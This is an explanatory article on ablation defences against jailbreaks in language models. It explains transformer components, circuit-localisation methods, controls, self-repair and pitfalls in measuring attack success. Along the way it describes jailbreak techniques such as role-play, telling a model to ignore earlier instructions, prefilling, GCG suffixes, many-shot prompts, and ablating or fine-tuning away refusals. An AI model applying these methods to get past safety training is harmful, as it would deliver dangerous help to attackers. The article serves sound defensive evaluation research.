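# Does Removing Model Components Remove Harmful Capability or Only Lower Jailbreak Success?

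## Jailbreaks, ablation and the two ways a harmful answer can fail

Developers usually train large language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for a bomb. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Some researchers defend against jailbreaks by ablation, which means switching off the parts of the model that seem to contribute to harmful answers. They then check whether the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge counts as successful, has fallen.

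The attack success rate (ASR) may fall because the model refuses more often, because it still agrees to help but has nothing useful to offer, or because the ablation damaged it so broadly that it answers everything poorly. These cases call for different conclusions about safety, especially when anyone can download the model and alter it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads them and adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an "information highway" that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer has two working parts,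 a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, h′ is the stream after the attention heads add their output, and h″ is the stream the next layer receives. Because every part adds to the same total, a researcher can remove one part's contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

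An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of that other position's value the head copies across. In "Put the flour in the bowl and stir it", a head might carry information about the flour to the position of "it". An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP layers often transform what the heads have gathered and retrieve facts. The entries of all these matrices are the weights, and a model of 8 billion parameters has roughly 8 billion of them.

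A component is any part that a researcher can remove separately: a single weight, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a connection that carries one part's output to another. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Single neurons, the units inside an MLP layer, often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, and many behaviours have redundant pathways. A component chosen for its role in harmful answers may therefore have other functions too, and other components may be able to replace it.

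### Switching a component off

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes ablation as deleting a component and observing the effect. The simplest way to delete a component is to multiply its output by zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a gate on each head and each MLP layer that multiplies the component's output by 1 or 0 before it enters the residual stream. When the gate is 0, the component contributes nothing to later layers, but its learned weights stay the same. Researchers can also ablate a single weight by setting that matrix entry to zero, or ablate a connection by changing only what one component receives from another, leaving the sender's other outputs alone.

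Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, with its average output over many inputs, or with its output on some other input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats these variants as different doses of one intervention, so two ablations of the same head may differ in strength.

Ablating an attention head with a gate applied at runtime offers no protection once the weights are public, because users can run the model without the gate. Setting the head's slice of the attention output matrix to zero has the same effect on the computation and is saved in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can still train those zeros to other values.

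Deleting a component may not fully remove its function. Later components can adjust to the missing input and partly preserve the behaviour, an effect researchers call self-repair. An ablation can therefore understate how much the component contributed in the intact model.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of data for this training. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a harmless response, usually a refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Preference comparisons contain two responses to the same request, with the harmless one labelled as better, and training makes the model more likely to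 give responses like it. Developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would be useless.

This training teaches the model when to decline, but it need not remove the model's ability to write what it could write before. The Google DeepMind report cites evidence that post-training has a rather shallow effect compared with pretraining. One account describes post-training as a thin wrapper around existing capabilities, and another places most of its effect in the first few tokens of the response.

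Jailbreaks exploit that shallowness in many ways. Attackers ask the model to play a character without rules, tell it to ignore its earlier instructions, hide the harmful question inside a maths problem, or fill the prompt with examples of the behaviour they want. Others run an automatic search for a string of characters that makes the model answer when added to the request. People who run the model on their own hardware can go further. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In refusal ablation, the attacker prunes away the model's ability to refuse, so ablation can be used for attack as well as defence.

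Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on a few harmful requests with full answers can undo its refusals, but it can also teach the model to produce harmful answers again after a defence has impaired that ability. Orgad and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning separately from attacks that don't teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

### Willingness and quality

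A harmful request yields a useful answer only if the model is both willing and able to give one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built both conditions into a scoring rule for answers to forbidden requests:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The term "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A grading model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the rule rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant answer that is neither specific nor convincing, such as incoherent text.

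The average of this score over many attempts is the expected harmfulness score H, and it splits into two factors:

H = c × q

Here c is the chance that the model complies, and q is the average quality of its answers when it does. The equation is exact even if compliance and quality depend on each other, because q is the average over compliant answers only.

A hypothetical model complies with 90% of jailbreak attempts and gives answers of quality 0.8. Two hypothetical defences each lower its score to the same value.

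| Hypothetical model | c | q | H under attack | H with refusal bypassed (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Defence A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Defence B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

Under attack the two defences look equally good. A standard measure from interpretability research does not separate them either. The necessity score that Barez and colleagues define is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. With H as the measure of performance, that gives 1 − 0.08/0.72, or about 0.89, for A and for B alike. In both cases a researcher could truthfully report that the ablated components were necessary for harmful answers. Only the last column shows that the model under defence A can still write everything it could write before. (A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would mislead in another way, with an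 ASR of 10% for A and 80% for B.)

An ablation can also lower both factors. With c = 0.3 and q = 0.27, the score is again about 0.08. Bypassing refusal raises it to 0.27, well above B's score and well below A's.

The last column assumes that q stays the same when c rises to 1, but it may change. One reason is selection. Suppose half the requests are easy, with answers worth 1.0, and half are hard, with answers worth 0.2. A model that refuses exactly the hard ones has q = 1.0. Bypassing its refusals lowers q to 0.6 without changing the model's abilities. The bypass can also lower q by damaging the model. Souly and colleagues report that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. An evaluator therefore has to apply the same bypass to the undefended model. If its quality also falls to 0.1, the 0.1 of defence B is no evidence that the ablation affected capability.

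Even if q is accurately measured as low, Defence B might have impaired harmful answers specifically, or it might have made the model write badly on every subject. These cases cannot be distinguished using H alone, so the model also has to be tested on harmless tasks of comparable difficulty.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

A developer who reports a lower harmfulness score might be making any of five claims, and evidence for one does not support the next.

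1. The defence stops this attack. To show it, an evaluator runs the same attack on the model before and after the ablation. The result covers that attack, on requests of that kind.
2. The model refuses more in general. Here c has to fall across attacks of different types, including some that the developer did not use when choosing what to ablate. The evaluator also has to try harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass otherwise.
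3. The model cannot produce the content even when it does not refuse. This is a claim about q. It calls for a refusal-disabled test, in which the evaluator bypasses or switches off refusals and grades what the model then writes.
4. Brief retraining does not bring the content back. The evidence is a relearning test: the evaluator fine-tunes the ablated model for a short time and tracks how fast the capability returns. *DETER* (2026) uses the term tamper resistance for how hard it is to recover a suppressed capability by such fine-tuning.
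5. The knowledge is absent. This takes a comparison with a model that never learned the material.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a defence can support a later claim without supporting an earlier one. Under Defence B, the model complies with 80% of attempts, which hardly supports the second claim but may well support the third.

The third and fifth claims also differ. Orgad and colleagues distinguish generating harmful responses from having the knowledge behind them. A model might be unable to write out a harmful procedure but still recognise that the request is harmful and explain its dangers, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

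The strictest version of the fifth claim comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the term for cases where the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. They treat refusal, making certain outputs less likely, scrambling internal representations and overwriting facts as different goals, each with its own baseline and evaluation.

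This guarantee is hard even to state for harmful capability. Nobody can list the documents that make up F for "bomb-making" without first deciding how much ordinary chemistry to include. Yoon and colleagues regard such targets as matters of policy. A developer who says that an ablated model no longer has the knowledge therefore needs to specify what the knowledge includes and which reference model lacks it.

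### Suppression and removal

A capability is suppressed if it does not appear under the conditions tested but someone can restore it with little effort. It is removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. This definition of removal follows the "gold standard" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, although that paper uses "capability suppression" more broadly, for everything up to and including complete removal.

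Removal is relative, and can be measured as the effort needed to restore the capability divided by the effort needed to create it from scratch. Suppose a comparable model without the capability needs 1,000 training steps to learn it. An ablated model that recovers in 50 steps has a ratio of 0.05, which indicates suppression, while one that needs 900 steps is close to removal. If the comparable model needed only 55 steps, however, recovery in 50 would also count as near-removal. The ablation would still give little protection, because an attacker could teach the capability to any similar model about as quickly.

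Neither definition depends on what the developer did to the model. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, sorts them by whether they aim at removal, typically by changing the parameters, or only at stopping certain outputs. If redundant pathways remain, or if a little training can reroute the computation around the gap, zeroing weights only suppresses the capability, even though it looks like removal under that scheme because the original values are gone.

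How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting and links them to the attacker's access. Behavioural suppression holds only against people who can do no more than send prompts, and only under standard conditions. At the middle level, the model's internal representation of the knowledge is weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. True forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained without the data, would hold even against someone with the weights. For a closed model that users reach only through the developer's servers, the Google DeepMind report considers partial progress worthwhile because anything that makes recovery harder lowers the risk. If the weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune the model directly on the forbidden material. Showing that the model fails when its refusals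 are off does not test the defence against that attacker.

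## Finding the components, removing them and running controls

Every ablation study begins with localisation, the procedure for choosing which components to remove. In an early example, *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) reduced toxic output from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by cutting 12 of its roughly 11,600 connections, with little damage to its performance on other text. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) used a standard compression method, which deletes weights that have little influence on how the model processes ordinary text, rather than targeting harmful output. Moderate pruning of this kind still made some chat models harder to jailbreak. A lower attack success rate after an ablation therefore does not show that the deleted parts had a special role in harmful answers. The evidence for that has to come from how the researchers chose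 the parts and what happened when they deleted others instead.

### Estimating what a cut would do

The surest way to learn what a connection does is to cut it and run the model again, but large models have too many connections for this to be practical. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) counted 1,592,881 connections in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every cut from two runs of the model and one calculation of gradients.

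The estimate concerns the loss L on a chosen answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A higher loss means a less likely answer. If a connection carries the activation e, and a researcher replaces it with e′, then

L(with e′) − L(with e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which the loss changes when e changes slightly. Mehrbod and colleagues set e′ to zero. A connection with e = 2 and a gradient of −0.3 then scores (0 − 2) × (−0.3) = 0.6, so cutting it should raise the loss on the jailbroken answer by about 0.6. Real activations are vectors, so the product is a dot product. They selected the connections with the largest absolute scores. These can include connections whose removal would make the harmful answer more likely, so the effects of cutting everything on the list could partly cancel.

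The formula also assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from e to e′. Suppose that the loss is 1 − e when e is below 1, and zero when e is above 1. With e = 2, cutting the connection raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at e = 2 is zero and so is the score. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, used a variant with integrated gradients, which takes the average gradient at m points on the line between the two values:

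score = (e − e′) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1, …, m

In the example, the average gradient is about −0.5, so the score is about 2 × (−0.5) = −1. This is the right size, and it is negative because the formula subtracts the replacement from the original. Park and colleagues averaged over 100 points and kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections before simplifying the circuit further.

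Scores for single connections miss how connections work together. Subnetwork probing, which Mehrbod and colleagues also tried, learns the whole selection at once. It places a mask M over the connections, with values close to 1 for those it keeps and close to 0 for those it cuts, and adjusts the mask's parameters θ to minimise

E[L(model under mask M(θ))] + Ω(θ)

The first term is the average loss over masks drawn at random during training. It is small when the remaining connections still produce the jailbroken answer. The second term grows with the number of connections kept, so training favours a small circuit that still produces that answer.

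Mehrbod and colleagues found their circuits with 100 jailbreak prompts and used 50 others to test faithfulness, which is whether the model still gives the same prediction when researchers cut everything outside the circuit. With fewer than 10% of the connections, circuits from edge attribution patching did poorly, while circuits of similar size from subnetwork probing did well. For their ablations, they used a subnetwork probing circuit with 5% of the connections, which is still about 80,000.

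### The answer used as the target

What a localisation method finds depends on which answer researchers use to compute the loss. Mehrbod and colleagues used the first token of a compliant answer, typically "Sure", or the first three tokens as the target. A connection that matters for producing "Sure" helps explain how the model starts to comply, but it may play no part in producing the chemistry or computer code that follows.

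Park and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks that used a simple jailbreak, which puts a harmful request into the past tense, for example by asking how people used to make a petrol bomb. They took 100 harmful requests, reworded each one 20 times in the past and present tense, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They then built circuits for requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and for requests that it refused in both. They chose as candidates the attention heads found only or mainly in the circuits of successful attacks.

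The comparison filters out heads that only process the past tense, since these should appear in both groups. But the successful attacks produced harmful answers and the failed ones produced refusals, so a head could stand out either because the past tense disrupts it or because it helps write harmful text. All MLP layers appeared in both groups, so the comparison excluded them, although they may have functioned differently in each. Since MLP layers often retrieve facts, the candidate heads provide little evidence about where the model stores its knowledge of petrol bombs.

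### Scoring single weights

Orgad and colleagues used full harmful answers as the target. They obtained these by pruning away each model's refusals and giving it 412 harmful requests. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), scores each weight W by

I = W × ∂L/∂W

and averages the score over the 412 answers. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I. For W = 0.5 and a gradient of −0.2, the score is −0.10, and zeroing the weight raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.10. That multiplies the probability of the answer by e^(−0.10), or about 0.90. This weight helps to produce the harmful answer and is a candidate for pruning.

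With a gradient of +0.2, the same weight would score +0.10, and zeroing it would make the harmful answer more likely. Ranking by absolute value would place the two cases equally. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and pruned only weights with negative scores. In a separate experiment they pruned the weights with the most positive scores, and the models refused less.

Many of the weights that help a model write instructions for a bomb also help it write instructions for a cake. To protect them, Orgad and colleagues computed a second score on 412 harmless requests and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. Here they used the absolute value, because a weight with a strong influence on ordinary answers is worth keeping whichever way it pushes. The set to prune is the difference

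S(p, q) = (top fraction q by harmful score) − (top fraction p by harmless score)

If the weight of 0.5 from the example is also among the top fraction p for harmless text, it stays in the model. This protects only weights that rank highly on the harmless examples used. The Alpaca examples excluded safety-related prompts, so they did not specifically protect the weights a model needs to answer legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

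Orgad and colleagues used another 100 harmful requests to choose the values of p and q that kept the most accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, while holding the harmfulness score below 0.1. Where no setting reached that level, they chose the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that reduced accuracy by no more than a tenth. A low score on those 100 requests partly reflects this selection, so the evidence has to come from other requests, and they used a separate dataset for that. The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of 8 billion.

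The score describes the effect of removing one weight while keeping all the others. Removing tens of thousands together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their scores, so the pruned model has to be tested directly. Scores computed on plain text worked substantially better than scores computed on text with the markup that separates chat turns. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markup leads the scores to pick out weights that handle the chat template and have little to do with harm.

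### Choosing by observation and choosing by training

A component that behaves unusually during a jailbreak, such as a head that attends strongly to the jailbreak text, is not necessarily a cause of the harmful answer. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that the text wrapped around a harmful request leads the model to comply by drawing attention away from the request. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, harmful wrappers did draw attention towards themselves, but about equally whether the model complied or refused.

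A second experiment fixed one jailbreak prompt and sampled 100 answers from each model. A simple linear classifier could often use the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B to predict whether the answer would comply. An accurate classifier shows only that the information is present at that point in the model. Deleting the component tests whether the answer depends on it.

Gautam and colleagues then ablated heads. They ranked the heads by three statistics that take little compute, and also by the measured effect of ablating them on a training set. Of the three statistics, the simplest, the change in the size of a head's output, led to the largest fall in compliance on new prompts. A crude statistic can evidently find useful heads, provided that ablation on new prompts confirms them.

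*ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing which heads to change before training, since the best choice may depend on how strongly they are changed. Its method freezes the model and learns which heads to rescale together with the scaling factors. On a DeepSeek model with 30 training examples, this defence raised the share of attacks rejected from 61.7% to 92.1%, while the earlier defence of Park and colleagues reached 62.1%. On OpenChat-3.5 with 120 examples, the earlier defence rejected slightly more attacks (97.6% against 97.4%) but also answered far fewer ordinary requests.

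These figures compare whole defences, which differ in how they scale heads as well as how they choose them. This kind of training also selects the heads through which it can most effectively change the model's answers. Those heads are useful to a defender for controlling the model, but they may not be the ones that produced harmful answers in the original model.

### Unit, strength and duration

Once researchers have a list of components, they have to decide which unit to change, how strongly to change it and for how long, and the studies differ on all three.

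| Study | Unit | Change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrbod and colleagues | Connection | Set to zero | First token of the answer |
| Park and colleagues | Attention head | Set to zero in a test, then scaled by learned factors | Scaling can be saved in the weights |
| Gautam and colleagues | Attention head | Set to zero, or scaled by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 | While the model runs |
| Obidov and colleagues | Attention head | Scaled by a factor that depends on the token | While the model reads the prompt |
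| Orgad and colleagues | Single weight | Set to zero | Permanent |

Cutting the connection between two components isolates one route through the model, but it is hard to turn into a lasting defence. The receiving component reads the residual stream, which sums the outputs of earlier components, and usually no single matrix entry holds the link between one head and another. The sender's contribution therefore has to be subtracted every time the model runs. Zeroing a head is simpler, but it removes everything the head does. Removing individual weights allows the finest selection and the change is easy to save, but the resulting list of tens of thousands of scattered weights does not by itself explain which computation failed.

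Whether an experiment finds an effect can depend on how strongly it changes a component. Gautam and colleagues compared full ablation with scaling a head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, and with nudging where the head attends. Fully ablating the top-ranked heads cut compliance with jailbreaks, while results on harmless requests stayed near their original level. The partial changes had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that mattered when fully ablated. A null result from halving a head's output is therefore poor evidence that the head is unimportant.

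Park and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, since scaling reduced attack success more than zeroing did. Their scaling was different in kind. They multiplied each number in a head's output by its own factor,

H′ = H ⊙ s

where H is the head's output, s is a vector of factors and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Zeroing the head is the case where every entry of s is 0, and the scaling in Gautam and colleagues' experiment gives every entry the same value. Park and colleagues instead trained s to make the model produce refusals to harmful requests. A trained vector can amplify some parts of a head's output and shrink others, so it amounts to a very small fine-tuning of the model. Its success shows that training can raise refusals through those heads. It is weaker evidence about what the heads did beforehand.

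How much of the answer the ablated model writes limits what an experiment can show about capability. Mehrbod and colleagues let the ablated model write only the first token, and the original model wrote the rest with its abilities intact. Any benefit therefore had to come from a different first token, typically one that led into a refusal. When they let the ablated model write the whole answer, it produced nonsense. An evaluator could not have told from that text whether the model had lost harmful capability or just the ability to write coherently.

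The scaling in Obidov and colleagues' defence stops when the answer begins, but it still influences the answer because each new token attends to the keys and values the transformer computed and stored while processing the prompt. Their defence assumes an attacker who can only send prompts. Someone with a copy of the model could leave out the scaling factors, because they depend on the input and cannot simply be multiplied into the weights.

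### Controls

A control repeats the ablation on components that the localisation method did not choose. Park and colleagues zeroed their selected heads in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and attack success fell by 4 to 13 percentage points. Zeroing random heads lowered it by about 1 to 2 points. The margin was narrow in Gemma-2-9B, where zeroing the selected heads lowered success from 38% to 34%. With 100 independent attempts, a rate of 38% has a standard error of about 5 points. Measuring such a small difference reliably takes many more attempts, or a comparison of the same prompts before and after ablation, and ideally several random sets of heads.

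Random components can also differ from the chosen ones in ways unrelated to harm, such as being in other layers or having smaller weights. Orgad and colleagues designed their random control to rule out these differences. For each weight matrix, they sorted the pruned weights into 20 groups by absolute size, then drew the same number of other weights from each size range in the same matrix. They repeated the draw three times, and pruning these random weights left harmfulness under every attack indistinguishable from that of the unpruned model.

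This result rules out the idea that deleting any 40,000 or so weights of that size would have worked. But the random pruning did no measurable damage, so general damage could still explain the effect of the targeted pruning. Suppose that a targeted ablation lowers a model's instruction-following score by 5 points and a random one doesn't change it. The targeted model could have become less harmful only because it follows instructions less well. A stricter control would delete weights that matter for some harmless skill until the model loses the same 5 points, and then compare the harmfulness scores.

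Orgad and colleagues came close to this when they applied B-TAP to factual recall, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions in place of the harmful requests. As they pruned more of the factual-recall weights, harmful output fell roughly in line with factual accuracy. When they targeted harmful answers instead, harmful output fell steeply while accuracy changed little. The contrast appeared in all three models they tested. It supports the claim that the harmful-answer weights are unusually separable from general ability, and also confirms that a harmfulness score can fall because a model has become worse at ordinary tasks.

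They also tested whether the exact ranking mattered by leaving the top-ranked weights in place and pruning a similar number from just below them. This also reduced harmful output, but by less. The gap was modest in Llama-3.1-8B and large in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and it widened when the attack also disabled refusals. In Llama, pruning the lower-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. The scores are therefore informative, but the effect tails off down the list, with no sharp boundary between weights that belong to a harmful circuit and weights that don't.

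Mehrbod and colleagues compared their brief ablation with an equally brief control, inserting a random first token. Any odd opening might disrupt a jailbreak, so only refusals beyond those the random token produces can be attributed to the circuit.

### Necessity, sufficiency and self-repair

A successful ablation with good controls shows that, on the prompts tested, the behaviour depended at least partly on the deleted components. In this sense the components are necessary. They would be sufficient if they could produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. Orgad and colleagues claim only that their weights are necessary, and report that the model collapses when those weights are kept and all the others are zeroed. Mehrbod and colleagues' faithfulness test does test sufficiency, but only for predicting how an answer opens, which is a much smaller task than writing the answer.

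Removing a component can stop a harmful answer without removing the capability behind it. For example, an attention head might signal to later layers that the request is about explosives. Without that head, the model may write a vague or incoherent answer, so the head was necessary. But the chemistry knowledge could still be intact in the MLP layers, and the model could use it again once a different prompt or a little training supplied the missing signal.

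Self-repair can also make necessity hard to detect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate during the same run, without any retraining.

Ablating heads one at a time can mislead. In a simple example, head A adds 1.0 to the score of a harmful token, and head B adds 0.8 only when A's signal is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 0.2, and ablating B alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers it by 1.0. A researcher who tested each head separately would rank A as minor and miss B.

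A researcher can measure the backup by ablating A twice. The first run holds B's output at its original value, and the total falls by the full 1.0. The second lets B's output change, and the total falls by 0.2. The difference of 0.8 is the self-repair. Self-repair is also a problem for gradient methods, since they estimate the effect of a small change. If B compensates only when A's signal has nearly vanished, the gradient estimate will be that deleting A lowers the total by 1.0, when it actually lowers it by 0.2.

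Subnetwork probing has a related weakness. If two routes can each produce the jailbroken answer, the size penalty favors a mask that keeps only one. The resulting circuit passes the faithfulness test, but when it is removed from the full model, the other route can still produce the answer.

Self-repair matters for defence as well as explanation, because a backup route that one attack does not use may serve another. An ablation can therefore look complete on the prompts used for localisation and fail on others. Orgad and colleagues' test of lower-ranked weights does not settle whether such backups exist, because it left the top-ranked weights in place. A researcher can check for backups directly by repeating the localisation on the ablated model. If new components score highly for harmful answers, the researcher can delete those too and see whether harmful output falls further.

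## Measuring how far jailbreak success falls

To evaluate an ablation, researchers usually run jailbreaks on the intact model and on the ablated one and compare the attack success rates (ASR). With n harmful requests and up to K attempts at each, the common definition is

ASR = (number of requests for which the judge accepts at least one of the K answers) / n

The attack success rate is a share of requests, although its name suggests a share of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates support a conclusion about safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is valid. For an ablation, that means choosing the requests, attacks, number of attempts, sampling settings and judge before seeing any results, and using the same ones for the original and ablated models. Some attacks, however, have to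 be rebuilt for the ablated model.

### Requests and attempts

The test requests should be ones whose answers would do harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included questions such as how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Only one of ten prompts about political activities asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without a jailbreak. If an ablation made a model refuse questions like the one about subscriptions, the ASR would fall only because the model had become worse at answering harmless requests.

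The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

How far an ablation lowers the ASR depends on how many attempts the attacker makes per request. Suppose an ablation halves p from 0.10 to 0.05 on every request. With one attempt, the ASR falls from 10% to 5%. With 50 attempts it falls only from 99.5% to 92.3%, so the ablation looks nearly useless. More attempts can also make the drop larger. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the ASR by less than one percentage point with one attempt, but from 63% to 10% with 100 attempts.

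Published comparisons have mixed success rates based on a single answer with rates based on the best of many. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the established one was scored on a single answer.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, can change the success rate over many attempts without changing the average rate for a single attempt. In experiments with two Llama 2 chat models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The success rate over 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An ablation that made a model's answers more erratic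 could likewise help an attacker who keeps trying, while leaving the single-attempt success rate unchanged.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-chat 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single attempt, but when each request was tried 100 times, half got at least one answer that a judge of usefulness accepted. In an informal check by hand, the share was about 42%. A refusal on one attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing, and a fall in single-attempt ASR may only mean that an attacker needs more tries.

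### Attacks built for the intact model

Some jailbreaks are tuned to the weights of one model. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for example, appends a string of tokens to a request and uses the model's gradients to replace tokens in that string until the model is likely to begin its response with an opening such as "Sure, here is". The suffix usually looks like gibberish, and it may stop working after a small change to the model.

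Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target model, from transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on another model. Reusing an old suffix after an ablation turns a direct attack into a transfer attack. Suppose suffixes succeed on 90% of requests to the intact model, and the same suffixes succeed on 20% after the ablation. If a new search against the ablated model raises success to 80%, most of the apparent protection came from reusing outdated suffixes.

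A static test, which reuses the old attacks, is still relevant to the risk from people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. But anyone with the ablated weights can search for new attacks, so a claim about open models also needs a re-optimised test, which repeats the search on the ablated model with the same number of steps and restarts as the original attack. If that search fails, a longer or different one might still succeed.

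Orgad and colleagues used 25 requests to search for a single GCG suffix, then tested it on other requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average StrongREJECT score on the test requests was 0.281 before pruning and 0.002 after. Their description doesn't make clear whether they ran a new search on the pruned model or reused the old suffix. If a new search reached only 0.002, even on the 25 requests used to find the suffix, that would be good evidence that the pruned model resists this attack. A reused suffix would show only that this string had stopped working.

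The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning for this attack and three others. In the many-shot attack, the prompt contains up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | Failed on intact model | Failed on intact model |
| Translation with role-play instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
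| Request encoded in Base64 | Model cannot decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Many-shot, 256 examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

An attack that fails on the intact model can't show what the ablation did. The GCG suffix made the Qwen models comply, but their answers were about Marvel characters or fitness tips, so Orgad and colleagues did not test the pruned versions.

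Averages over attacks can hide a weak point. Across the three attacks on Llama in the table, pruning lowers the mean score by 74%. An attacker who can choose will use the most effective one, however, and the highest score falls by only 44%. (This comparison is rough, because the many-shot test used other requests and kept the best of three tries.)

How much pruning helps also depends on the strength of the attack. With no examples in the prompt, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.080 to 0.001, a fall of about 99%. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the intact one 0.218, so pruning brought no measurable benefit. A single percentage for many-shot jailbreaking would therefore be misleading for Llama. By contrast, both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 at every prompt length.

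### A reduction of "up to 80%"

Mehrbod and colleagues presented their ablation of Llama-2-7B-chat at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and in the abstract they report that it reduced attack success by "up to 80%". They built jailbreaks by adding suffixes from an improved version of GCG to harmful requests. One set covered harmful requests in general and the other only hacking and theft. The ablation applied only to the first token of each answer, and the control put a random token in its place. These are the refusal rates they found:

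| Source of the first token | General harmful set | Hacking set |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ablated model, circuit found with a one-token target | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Ablated model, circuit found with a three-token target | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The 80% appears to be the refusal rate of 0.80, the best of the four results for ablation. That rate amounts to an 80% reduction in attack success only if the intact model refused none of the test prompts and every answer that was not a refusal was a successful attack. The intact model plausibly refused few of them, since the suffixes were meant to prevent refusals, but the table has no row for the intact model. If it already refused 20% of the prompts, attack success fell from 80% to 20%, a 75% reduction. Mehrbod and colleagues also do not explain how they decided whether an answer was a refusal.

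Compared with the random token, the only baseline available, the share of prompts that the model did not refuse fell by 50 percentage points on the general set (from 70% to 20%) and by 20 points on the hacking set (from 72% to 52%). The missing row matters here as well, because a refusal rate of about 30% with a random token could mean that any odd opening disrupts these jailbreaks, or that about 30% of them never worked.

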